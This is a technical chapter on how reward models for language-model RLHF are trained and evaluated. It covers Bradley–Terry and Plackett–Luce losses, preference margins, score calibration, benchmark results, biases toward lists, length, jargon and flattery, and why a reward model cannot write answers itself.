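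Lambert points out that averaging also gives each prompt equal weight. Without it, a prompt with nine responses would count six times as much as a prompt with four, because it contains 36 comparisons instead of 6.

Meta reduced the computation in a different way for Llama 3. For some prompts, a labeller had edited the better of two responses to improve it, which gave three ranked responses with the edited one first. Meta put each prompt and all its responses into one text, with the responses in random order, and the network processed them together. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes this as an approximation to scoring each response separately, and reports faster training with no loss of accuracy.

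Most developers still train on the data only once. Meta did so for Llama 2 after longer training led to overfitting. But Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) found in *ResponseRank* that the best number of passes depended on the test. Their ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicted held-out comparisons from its own dataset best after two passes, but did best on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, after three. The later gains were mostly in detecting whether a response stuck to the prompt, a skill that seems to carry over to new data even while the network memorises other things.

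### Scoring the whole ranking at once

Splitting a ranking of four responses into pairs treats the six comparisons as if a different person had made each one. Six separate comparisons could come out in 2^6, or 64, ways. Only 24 of these correspond to a ranking, and the other 40 contain a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. A labeller who puts the responses in order can never produce a circle, so the pairwise calculation assigns some probability to outcomes that cannot happen.

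The Plackett–Luce model avoids this by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of all four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, a response's chance is its share of the strength still available:

$$P(A, B, C, D) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C} + e^{r_D}} \times \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B} + e^{r_C} + e^{r_D}} \times \frac{e^{r_C}}{e^{r_C} + e^{r_D}}$$

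With the untrained scores from the example, the strengths are 2.718, 1, 1.649 and 0.607, and the probability of the labeller's ranking is

$$0.455 \times 0.307 \times 0.731 = 0.102$$

The smallest factor is 0.307, for choosing B from a group in which C has a higher score. Minimizing the negative logarithm of the ranking's probability would again raise B's score and lower C's. The last factor, a choice between two responses, is the Bradley–Terry probability for C and D, and for K = 2 the two models are identical. The most probable ranking under these scores is A, C, B, D, at 0.143. If all the scores were equal, every ranking would have a probability of 1/24, or 0.042.

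The formula can also describe a labeller who sees each response's score with some random error added and ranks the responses by these noisy scores (Sargood, Gallup and colleagues, 2026, *Steered Not Stirred*). If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the rankings have exactly the Plackett–Luce probabilities.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared splitting rankings into pairs with using each ranking whole. They assumed that labellers rank according to the Plackett–Luce model and that the true score is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response. Under these assumptions, they proved that both methods approach the true weights as the number of rankings grows, so OpenAI's practice of splitting rankings into pairs is sound in principle.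 They also proved that, with large amounts of data, using the whole ranking gives estimates that vary less around the true weights.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on artificial data with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings. The whole-ranking method had smaller errors with four responses, and a larger advantage with nine.

The proof is less decisive for actual reward models. It covers a network in which only the last layer learns, while InstructGPT's training also changed the features that layer uses. The efficiency advantage holds in the limit of large data. For finite amounts, Zhu and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for whole rankings than for pairs, although they think this is because their bound is loose. The data also came from the model that the whole-ranking method assumes, and people may not rank that way. For example, someone might start by discarding the worst response.

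*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) reviews work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who proved that longer rankings can make learning more efficient under the Plackett–Luce model if the responses are informative enough. In their experiments, however, splitting the same rankings into pairs took less computation and gave better results.

The same review reports Xu and Kankanhalli's finding that both models are sensitive to small changes when preferences are almost certain. Suppose people prefer A to B and C to B 99 percent of the time each. A and C then have equal scores, so the model predicts an even split between them. If the preference for A over B rises to 99.9 percent, the model predicts that people will prefer A to C 91 percent of the time. A change of less than one percentage point in one comparison, which no company has enough data to measure, has changed another by 41 points. Xu and Kankanhalli proved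 that the Plackett–Luce model is less sensitive to such changes than Bradley–Terry when it uses longer rankings.

Developers have used both methods. The Starling assistants, which Lambert lists among the popular early models trained with RLHF, learned from a Plackett–Luce reward model. But the pairwise loss is still the usual choice, and it has practical advantages. It works for datasets that contain only pairs, and if a labeller ties two responses, the program can drop that comparison and keep the rest.

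### Using the size of a preference

Both losses ignore how much better one response was than another. Even when labellers record this, the most common practice is to keep only the winner, but researchers have tried several ways of using it.

**Margins.** Meta's labellers for Llama 2 compared two responses at a time and marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta then subtracted a margin m from the score gap, with larger margins for stronger preferences:

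$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m)$$

Take A and B from the example, with a gap of 1. If the labeller called A significantly better and the margin is 3, the loss rises from 0.313 to 2.127, and the push on the two scores from 0.269 to 0.881. The network now has to put A well over 3 points ahead before the loss becomes small. Meta tried two sets of margins, one running from 1 down to 0 and one from 3 down to 0. *Llama 2* reports the percentage of held-out comparisons that each helpfulness reward model got right:

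| Largest margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| 1 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| 3 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The gains are small. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of 14 weekly batches, so the test set had at most 14,000, and the sampling error on an overall figure is at least 0.4 points. Results improved most on the clearest pairs, but the larger margin slightly worsened them on close ones.

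The margin also split the scores into two clumps, one high and one low, and a larger margin made the split sharper. Meta saw this as a possible problem for the reinforcement learning that follows, which can be sensitive to how scores are spread out. It removed the margin for Llama 3 after seeing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". A plausible reason is that, with enough comparisons, the network can learn the size of the gaps between responses from wins and losses alone.

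**Scaling the loss.** Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, without changing the gap. This is equivalent to including a strong preference in the data three times. Once the network has learned a pair well, scaling pushes the scores apart much less than a margin does. At a gap of 5, a margin of 3 still produces a push of 0.119, while tripling the loss produces a push of 0.020. Scaling therefore gives clear preferences more weight in training without forcing their scores ever further apart.

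**Regression.** If labellers have rated each response separately, the network can learn to predict the ratings without comparisons. The usual loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. If A, B, C and D had ratings of 4, 3, 3 and 1, the scores from the example would have squared errors of 9, 9, 6.25 and 2.25. Training would pull all four scores towards their ratings, which fixes the scale of the scores as well as their order. But B and C would have the same target, even though the labeller ranked B higher.

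Until 2024 nobody had compared regression and Bradley–Terry fairly, because they need different kinds of data. Turning ratings into comparisons did not settle the matter either. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that such comparisons made poor training data for a Bradley–Terry model. They therefore trained one 70-billion-parameter model on their labellers' ratings and another on the same labellers' direct preferences. The table gives the results on RewardBench, a test of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response:

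| Training method | Starting from the language model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| With a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| With a scaled loss | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | |

Regression beat ordinary Bradley–Terry by 1.5 points but the scaled version by only 0.3, which is too little to mean much on a test of this size. Adding the margin did not improve the score when training started from the language model. The best model was trained first on the ratings and then on the preferences with the scaled loss. Extrapolating the resulting change in the weights raised its score from 93.7 to 94.1, the highest on the public leaderboard at the time.

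Ordinary Bradley–Terry had the best score of the four methods on mathematics and programming, 97.9, when training started from the language model, but it did worse on safety and on choosing between a good response and a great one. The researchers had fewer than 7,000 comparisons for training, against Meta's 1.4 million for Llama 2, so information about the strength of each preference may have been unusually useful to them. They kept using the scaled loss in later work, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) cites the same comparison of methods as its reason for choosing it.

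The margins and multipliers of 3, 2 and 1 are guesses. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object that these methods don't model how a person decides between "better" and "slightly better", so developers can only choose the numbers by trial and error, and must choose again whenever the labels change. They raise the same objection to Gunter and colleagues' method, which replaces the labeller's verdict with a fixed probability, such as 95 percent for the strongest preferences and 65 percent for the weakest.

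Their alternative borrows a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the range of possible score gaps with thresholds and learns their positions from the data. Suppose "slightly better" lies between thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5, and the gap between two responses is 1.0. The probability that the labeller says "slightly better" is then

$$\sigma(1.5 - 1.0) - \sigma(0.5 - 1.0) = 0.622 - 0.378 = 0.245$$

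Half of the remaining probability goes to stronger preferences, and the other half goes to ties and preferences for the other response. If labellers tend to save "significantly better" for extreme cases, training will automatically move its threshold outwards. The method needs a penalty on large values. Otherwise, if the network can put every training example in the right category, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging all the scores and thresholds together, much as it could with a single ranking.

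Afsharrad and colleagues report that their method matched or outperformed the older ones on several tests. Their models also predicted the strength of a preference to within one category about 85 percent of the time. This standard is lenient, since a prediction of "about equal" counts as a success even when the labeller rated either response "slightly better". The stronger argument for the method is that developers no longer have to guess the numbers.

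**Preference strength from other signals.** Asking labellers how strong a preference is takes extra work, and their answers are noisy. Kaufmann and colleagues looked for this information in other signals, such as how long the labeller took to decide. People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. But some people are slower than others, and long texts take longer to read, so the same decision time can reflect different preference strengths.

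ResponseRank only compares response times within a group where they should be roughly comparable, such as the judgements of one labeller. It ranks the comparisons in that group from fastest to slowest and applies the Plackett–Luce model to the score gaps instead of the scores. It also adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking, so the reward model is trained to give every real comparison a larger gap than that.

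Suppose the labeller preferred A to D in two seconds and B to C in nine. The untrained scores give gaps of 1.5 and −0.5, so the probability of the correct order is

$$\frac{e^{1.5}}{e^{1.5} + e^{-0.5} + e^{0}} \times \frac{e^{-0.5}}{e^{-0.5} + e^{0}} = 0.736 \times 0.378 = 0.278$$

The second factor is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability for B and C, and training on it pushes B above C as before. Training on the first factor also pushes A to beat D by more than B beats C. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix in data that has no times.

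In simulations where response times reflected the strength of preferences, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full dataset while using 61 to 83 percent of the data. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the times, which confirms that it came mainly from the times.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared AI responses, with four judgements of each pair. ResponseRank performed poorly when it relied on these people's real response times, probably because they also had to rate their confidence, judge several separate qualities and write justifications, so the times covered much more than the decision. Using people's stated strength of preference raised the score on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over Bradley–Terry, which could easily be chance.

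Agreement between people worked much better. When ResponseRank treated a preference as strong if all four judges shared it and weak if they were split, the score rose by an average of 3.0 points across 30 training runs. ResponseRank also matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30 percent fewer pairs. The saving is smaller than it sounds because each pair needs several judges, whereas OpenAI mostly paid for one.

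## What does the score mean, and how well does it predict people's choices?

A reward model's score for a single response means very little by itself. Training uses only the differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so only those differences have a definite meaning.

### Only the gaps count

Adding the same constant c to the score of every response to one prompt does not change the Bradley–Terry probabilities, because it cancels:

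$$\sigma\big((r_A + c) - (r_B + c)\big) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the loss, because the loss depends only on the differences between those scores. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt. InstructGPT's training set had 33,207 prompts, so there are 33,207 constants that the rankings cannot determine.

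In the following example, two networks score two responses to each of two prompts, one asking for a haiku and the other for a child's dose of a medicine.

| Response | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Better haiku | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Worse haiku | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Better answer on the dose | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Worse answer on the dose | −1.0 | 3.0 |

Both networks predict that 82 percent of labellers will choose the better haiku and 88 percent will choose the better answer on the dose, so they have the same loss on any set of labels. But the first network scores the better haiku above both answers on the dose, while the second scores it below both. A response that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

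A high score doesn't show that a response is good, either. If all the answers on the dose are dangerous, the labeller still has to put one first, and the ranking looks just like a ranking of excellent answers.

In practice, the constants are not random, because one network computes all the scores. If the network has learned to give rude responses lower scores, it will probably do so even when every response to a prompt is rude. Scores on different prompts may therefore carry some information about absolute quality, but the training does not check that information.

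Developers can still compare two policies by their average scores on the same prompts, since the constants cancel, but average scores don't show whether a single policy is better at poetry than at medicine.

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, a gap of 2 between the scores of two responses means that 88 percent of labellers would choose the higher-scoring one, whatever the prompt. But the gap measures how predictable the choice is, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, so the gap between them can be wide even though the mistake may matter little.

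### Do full rankings fix the scale?

A ranking of nine responses contains more information than a single comparison, so it might seem to settle where zero is. The Plackett–Luce formula shows that it does not. Adding c to every score multiplies every response's strength by e^c, which cancels at each step of the ranking:

$$\frac{e^{r_A + c}}{e^{r_A + c} + e^{r_B + c} + e^{r_C + c} + e^{r_D + c}} = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B} + e^{r_C} + e^{r_D}}$$

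The ranking A, B, C, D in the earlier example had a probability of 0.102, and adding ten points to all four scores would not change it. Sargood and colleagues state the general result that rankings determine the reward only up to an additive constant. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the same fact to derive a way to train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In the derivation, a term that depends only on the prompt cancels for full rankings as well as for pairs.

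Training on pairs and training on whole rankings both fix the size of the gaps, but neither fixes the zero.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes the alternative of training on ratings given to each response separately. Unlike rankings, these ratings set a zero point for the score, but people use rating scales inconsistently.

After training InstructGPT's reward model, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI shifted all its scores by the same amount so that the demonstrations labellers had written scored zero on average. This choice of zero is only a convention, because the loss would have been the same with any other set of responses as the reference.

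A single shift also cannot correct thousands of separate constants. If demonstrations for poetry prompts averaged +3 and an equal number for factual prompts averaged −3, the overall average would already be zero, so the shift would change nothing. A poem with a score of +1 would then be worse than a typical poetry demonstration, and a factual answer with a score of −1 would be better than a typical factual demonstration.

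### Teaching the model what is good enough

Rho (2025), in *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, sets the score's zero point by letting labellers either choose the best response to a prompt or reject them all. Economists who study consumer choice call this second choice the outside option, because a shopper can always leave without buying anything.

The model treats rejection as one more item in the choice, with a score of exactly zero and therefore a strength of 1. For two responses, the chance that the labeller chooses A is

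$$P(A) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{1 + e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

If A scores 1 and B scores −0.5, the labeller chooses A 63 percent of the time, B 14 percent and neither 23 percent. Adding 1 to both scores now lowers the chance of choosing neither to 10 percent, so the data can determine the constant for each prompt. A positive score means that a labeller would accept the response more often than reject it if it were the only one on offer.

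The standard for acceptance can differ between prompts. For example, labellers may reject a factual answer for one small error but accept a poem with several weak lines. A score of zero marks the point of acceptance in both cases.

Developers must not rebalance such data. Suppose labellers reject every response in half of the tasks, and a developer discards half of those tasks. This doubles the apparent odds of acceptance, which raises every score by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Some responses that labellers would usually reject then get positive scores.

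Rho tested the method on a small scale, with a 270-million-parameter language model that learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward model's task was to identify continuations that were positive enough. The program generated up to 32 continuations of each prompt and returned the one with the highest score. As the number of continuations rose from 1 to 32, the average true quality improved, but the number of unacceptable responses with a positive score rose from 104 to 210. With more candidates, there are more chances for a bad response to get a high score by mistake.

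To reduce false acceptances, Rho raised the threshold as the number of candidates grew, from 0.26 for four to 0.75 for 32. The program generated 16 candidates, stopped if one passed, and otherwise generated 16 more. This cut false acceptances from 210 to 63, but it also cut the number of acceptable responses that passed from 1,539 to 1,053.

The labels came from a program rather than from people. A sentiment classifier scored each continuation, and the program added random noise from the distribution that the reward model assumes. The experiment shows that the method works when its assumptions are true, but it doesn't test whether real labellers have a consistent enough idea of "acceptable".

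### How often does the model agree with people?

Reward models are usually judged by how often, in new comparisons, they give the higher score to the response a person chose. Guessing would score 50 percent. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, then repeated this for each group. The models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labellers whose rankings they were trained on, and 69.6 percent of those made by the unseen group.

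These figures look low, but labellers agreed with each other on only 72.6 percent of comparisons. That figure is not necessarily the ceiling for a reward model. The ceiling depends on how the disagreement is distributed:

- If every pair has a better response and each labeller picks it 84 percent of the time, two labellers agree on about 73 percent of pairs. A perfect reward model always picks the better response, so it matches a labeller 84 percent of the time.
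- If labellers are unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and evenly split on the rest, two labellers again agree on about 73 percent of pairs. No reward model can then do better than 73 percent, because half of its predictions on the split pairs will be wrong whatever it does.

The highest achievable accuracy is somewhere between 73 and 84 percent, so InstructGPT's reward models fell short of it by anywhere from almost nothing to about eleven points. The published figures don't narrow that range, but they do show that the reward models predicted one labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice would have.

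Accuracy also doesn't measure how confident the model is. A reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often people choose each response. For example, among pairs whose scores differ by 2, people choose the higher-scoring response 88 percent of the time if the model is well calibrated. The usual loss is lowest on average when the predicted probability equals the true one, so training encourages calibration, but only for the kind of pairs in the training data.

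A single score also doesn't show how divided raters are, so a response that half of them love and half dislike can get the same score as one they all find mediocre. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, looked at datasets in which several people had judged the same responses. In one, 24 percent of responses got both low and high ratings for helpfulness.

Their reward model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. The scores formed separate clusters for 63 percent of the responses that had divided people this sharply, but also for 38 percent of those on which people had roughly agreed, so the clusters are only a weak sign of disagreement. The spread of scores was still useful for identifying uncertain predictions. On one test of helpfulness, the model picked the right response in 80.8 percent of pairs, and in 88.1 percent when it skipped the 30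 percent of pairs with the least certain predictions. An ordinary reward model could do something similar by skipping pairs with a small gap between the two scores.

### What do the 2026 tests measure?

Developers now compare reward models on public tests, most of which don't measure agreement with people. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six categories, and about 70 percent of them come from real conversations with chatbots. In five of the categories, the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones, and passes if the right one gets the highest score, so guessing would score 25 percent.

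The researchers decided which responses were right by various means, including simple programs, majority votes, language models and manual checks. The table shows what distinguishes the right responses and how the top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, did in each category:

| Category | What makes a response right | Top model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | It has no factual errors | 84.6 |
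| Precise instructions | It obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | It reaches the correct answer | 77.6 |
| Safety | It complies or refuses when it should | 96.7 |
| Focus | It answers the question that the user put | 98.4 |
| Ties | It is one of several equally valid answers | 81.2 |

The average is 84.1, which a year later was still the highest score among the single-score reward models compared in *Skill-RM* (2026). In the weakest category, the best reward model gets a third of the prompts wrong, although the researchers' short programs check the constraints reliably.

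The "Ties" category tests the gaps between scores as well as their order. For the prompt "Name a color of the rainbow", every correct answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Scores of 2.0 for red, 1.8 for green and 0.5 for brown would pass. Scores of 4.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for the same answers would keep the order but fail the second condition, and a policy trained on them would learn to answer "red" every time.

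RM-Bench is another widely used test. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) explains that it targets two weaknesses in reward models, missing subtle errors and favouring a polished style. In its hard pairs, the wrong response looks more polished than the right one. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores by difficulty. An older reward model with 27 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, got 88.9 percent of the easy pairs right but only 42.1 percent of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The best of the newer Skywork models, with 8 billion parameters, got 97.6 percent of the easy pairs and 93.5 percent of the hard ones right.

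Reward models can therefore be built without this weakness, but many still have it. On hard pairs, the Qwen3-based models in the same series scored from 54.8 percent (0.6 billion parameters) to 70.1 percent (8 billion).

Progress has been much slower on predicting what people choose. Wang, He and colleagues compiled results for many reward models in September 2026, including the human-preference part of a test called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Most conventional reward models scored between 59 and 65 percent on it, and the best scored 70.6. A few of the results show how little the tests agree:

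| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | Human preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 82.6 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 76.7 | 72.2 | 64.2 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 65.9 | 52.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8 | 64.7 | 62.2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 45.5 | 67.1 | 62.8 |

Starling scores 31 points lower than QRM-Gemma on RewardBench 2 but 10 points higher on human preference. A model can therefore be good at finding the correct answer but barely better than chance at predicting which of two answers a person will prefer.

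The figures in the last column are probably low partly because people disagree. In an older Anthropic dataset, labellers agreed only about 63 percent of the time. By the same reasoning as for InstructGPT, the ceiling for such data would be between 63 and 75 percent, so a score of 70.6 could be close to it.

### Do good scores predict useful training?

Malik and colleagues checked whether RewardBench 2 predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They generated 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills, and had each of 113 reward models choose one. The results correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses.

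The benchmark score is a much weaker guide to results in reinforcement learning. The researchers used PPO to train the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests, with each of 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores gave poor results. Above a modest level, higher benchmark scores brought no clear benefit, and reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged around 60 on the tests.

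The reward model's origin mattered more. Results dropped sharply when it came from a different starting model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other benchmarks and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of downloading the model.

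Wang, He and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, though they trained policies with only three reward models. ArmoRM had the highest RewardBench 2 score, 66.5, but its policy had the lowest score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, 71.5. FsfairX had the lowest RewardBench 2 score, 62.9, and its policy scored 73.6 on MT-Bench. Wang, He and colleagues' own model scored 65.6, and its policy scored 74.8. Three cases prove little, but they give no reason to trust small differences in RewardBench 2 scores.

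### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

A reward model can learn any feature that helps it predict the labels, including those that have little to do with quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured five of these: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to each of about 100 prompts to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result without it, so that both versions had gone through rewriting. Three people judged each pair. The study tested four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, and three commercial language models used as judges.

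The models gave the version with a list a higher score 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version a higher score 60.1 percent of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from the majority human choice on 39.4 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

The figure for lists is the largest, but lists are the least serious problem because people preferred them too. The reward models' scores differed from people's choices on only about 15 percent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed on more than 50 percent, which is worse than chance.

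Some of a reward model's preference for lists and jargon comes from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one response had a list, labellers chose it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. A reward model can turn such a mild tendency into a near-certain choice even when its probabilities are correct. If two responses differ only in that one has a list, and lists win 65.5 percent of the time, the correct gap in scores is ln(65.5/34.5), or about 0.64. That gap is small, but it always favours the list, so choosing the higher-scoring response always selects the list. Counting how often a reward model prefers lists therefore overstates how strongly it prefers them, and the size of the gap would be a better measure.

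This argument does not apply to the results on vagueness and jargon, because people who saw the same pairs mostly preferred the version the reward models scored lower. Technical terms may often have appeared in training answers that were better for other reasons, and the reward models gave higher scores for the terms themselves.

In the test for flattery, the reward models chose the more agreeable response about half the time, roughly as often as people did. The commercial language models chose it 75 to 85 percent of the time. The test used invented opinions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", so it may not cover the personal situations in which people most want agreement.

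Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the biases through further training on pairs in which the exaggerated version always lost. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and performance on the original RewardBench changed little. A later section covers what happens when a policy trains against a reward model that still has these biases.

### Whose taste does it learn?

Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than "human values" in general. The labellers ranked the responses, but the researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. More than 96 percent of the data was in English.

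The small drop from 72.4 to 69.6 percent on unseen labellers shows that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of particular people. But the unseen labellers belonged to the same team of about 40 contractors and followed the same instructions. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the models would predict the choices of people OpenAI would not have hired, or of users who disagree with the instructions.

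When groups disagree, a single score has to combine their preferences. Suppose 60 percent of labellers slightly prefer a blunt answer and 40 percent find it deeply offensive. The reward model learns a gap of ln(60/40), or about 0.4, in favour of the blunt answer, because the labels don't record how strongly anyone feels. Wang, He and colleagues cite a more general result, proved by Siththaranjan and colleagues. If the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as a labeller's group, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count. Roughly, this rule favours responses that would often beat the alternatives, and the top-ranked response can differ from the one with the highest average benefit.

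### Traits from the pretrained model

Some of a reward model's preferences come from the language model it was built on, rather than from the labellers or the researchers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built from two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. In earlier work, Christian and other colleagues compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom".

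To see whether this pattern was general, the researchers used a list of 263 words that psychologists associate either with agency, such as "success" and "skills", or with communion, such as "friends" and "relationships". They compared the words' ranks instead of their raw scores because each model's scores have their own zero. Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

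Both families still had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring answers. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The same difference existed before fine-tuning, in the probabilities that the underlying language models gave to these words. Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical data, starting from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion. The gap was widest early in training and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. This would be expected if the comparisons contain little evidence about such questions, because the starting weights would then decide the answer.

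The difference between the Llama and Gemma models largely disappeared when the training data grew to about 100,000 comparisons. A third family, Qwen, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did, and it still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons.

One-word answers are a narrow test, but the earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several words. So the developer's choice of base model can affect which answers a reward model favours, even when the labellers and their rankings are the same.

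## Why can a reward model not serve as an assistant by itself?

A model can be deployed as an assistant if it can answer a user without help from another model. Three of the four models in Karpathy's pipeline can at least attempt this, because they output a probability for every possible next token, and a program can generate text from those probabilities alone. The reward model outputs only a single number scoring existing text, so it can't write an answer by itself.

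| Model | What goes in | What comes out | Can it answer a user unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | The text so far | 50,257 probabilities for the next token | Unreliably |
| Fine-tuned model | The text so far | 50,257 probabilities for the next token | Yes |
| Reward model | A prompt and a finished response | One number | No |
| Final policy | The text so far | 50,257 probabilities for the next token | Yes |

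Sample code from Skywork, a developer of reward models, shows what a user would get. The prompt is a word problem in which Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits them equally with her two siblings. The code already contains two answers. One correctly reaches 3 apples each. The other divides the 9 apples by two instead of three, gets 4.5 and concludes that each person gets 4.

A reward model with 8 billion parameters gives the right answer to a question a score of 13.69 and the wrong answer −9.19. A model with 27 billion parameters gives them 0.56 and −8.5. Both models score the right answer much higher, but they only score answers they are given, so a user who typed in only the question would not get an answer.

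A developer could put back the output layer that produces next-token probabilities, but training the reward model usually changes the layers underneath, and the loss does nothing to preserve their ability to predict text. The resulting model would probably write worse than the fine-tuned model the developer started with.

Lambert describes one exception to the standard design, an early model for checking solutions to school mathematics problems. Because it learned to predict the next token as well as judge correctness, it can still generate text. This joint training did not become the default, so the usual reward model has only its single output.

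### Could a program search for the best text?

A reward model can score any text, so in principle a program could score every possible response and show the user the winner. A response of 100 tokens is about 75 words long. With GPT-3's vocabulary, the number of such responses is

$$50{,}257^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

Searching for the response that a reward model scores highest is impractical, even if the search skips the nonsense that makes up nearly all possible responses. With only two plausible tokens at each step of a 100-token response, a computer that scored a billion responses per second would need about 40 trillion years to score them all. The search would also need a language model to identify the plausible tokens, and that model could write the answer without the search.

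Building the response one token at a time takes much less computation. The program tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token, keeps the one with the highest score, and then does the same for each token after it. A response of a hundred tokens requires computing about five million scores, which is feasible.

A program that uses a reward model to choose each token has to score unfinished responses, but the labellers ranked finished ones. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on full responses may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. In their example, the reward model gives every unfinished response a score of zero and only the complete text its proper score. It would fit the rankings perfectly, but it would give the program no guidance until the last token.

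Rashid and colleagues fix this by also training the reward model on the beginnings of responses. They assume that the first few tokens of a winning response are better than the first few tokens of a losing one. Even then, their method chooses each token by a combined score:

$$\log P(\text{token} \mid \text{text so far}) + \beta \, r(\text{text so far and token})$$

P is the probability from an ordinary language model, r is the reward model's score, and β is the weight given to that score. The language model also supplies the short list of candidate tokens, so the method still depends on a model that can generate text.

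### Would the highest-scoring text be any good?

Even if a faster method could find the highest-scoring response, that response would probably be a bad answer. The training loss depends only on the scores of responses in the training data, so it doesn't directly limit the scores of other texts, such as random strings of tokens. These strings hardly ever appear in the training data because labellers mostly rank responses sampled from language models, which rarely produce them.

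Training on ordinary responses also affects the reward model's scores for strange ones, and those scores may usually be low. But there are so many possible texts that even rare mistakes are enough to make a search for the highest-scoring response unreliable. If the reward model gave an undeserved high score to only one text in 10^100, there would still be 10^370 such texts among responses of 100 tokens, and the search would tend to find one of them.

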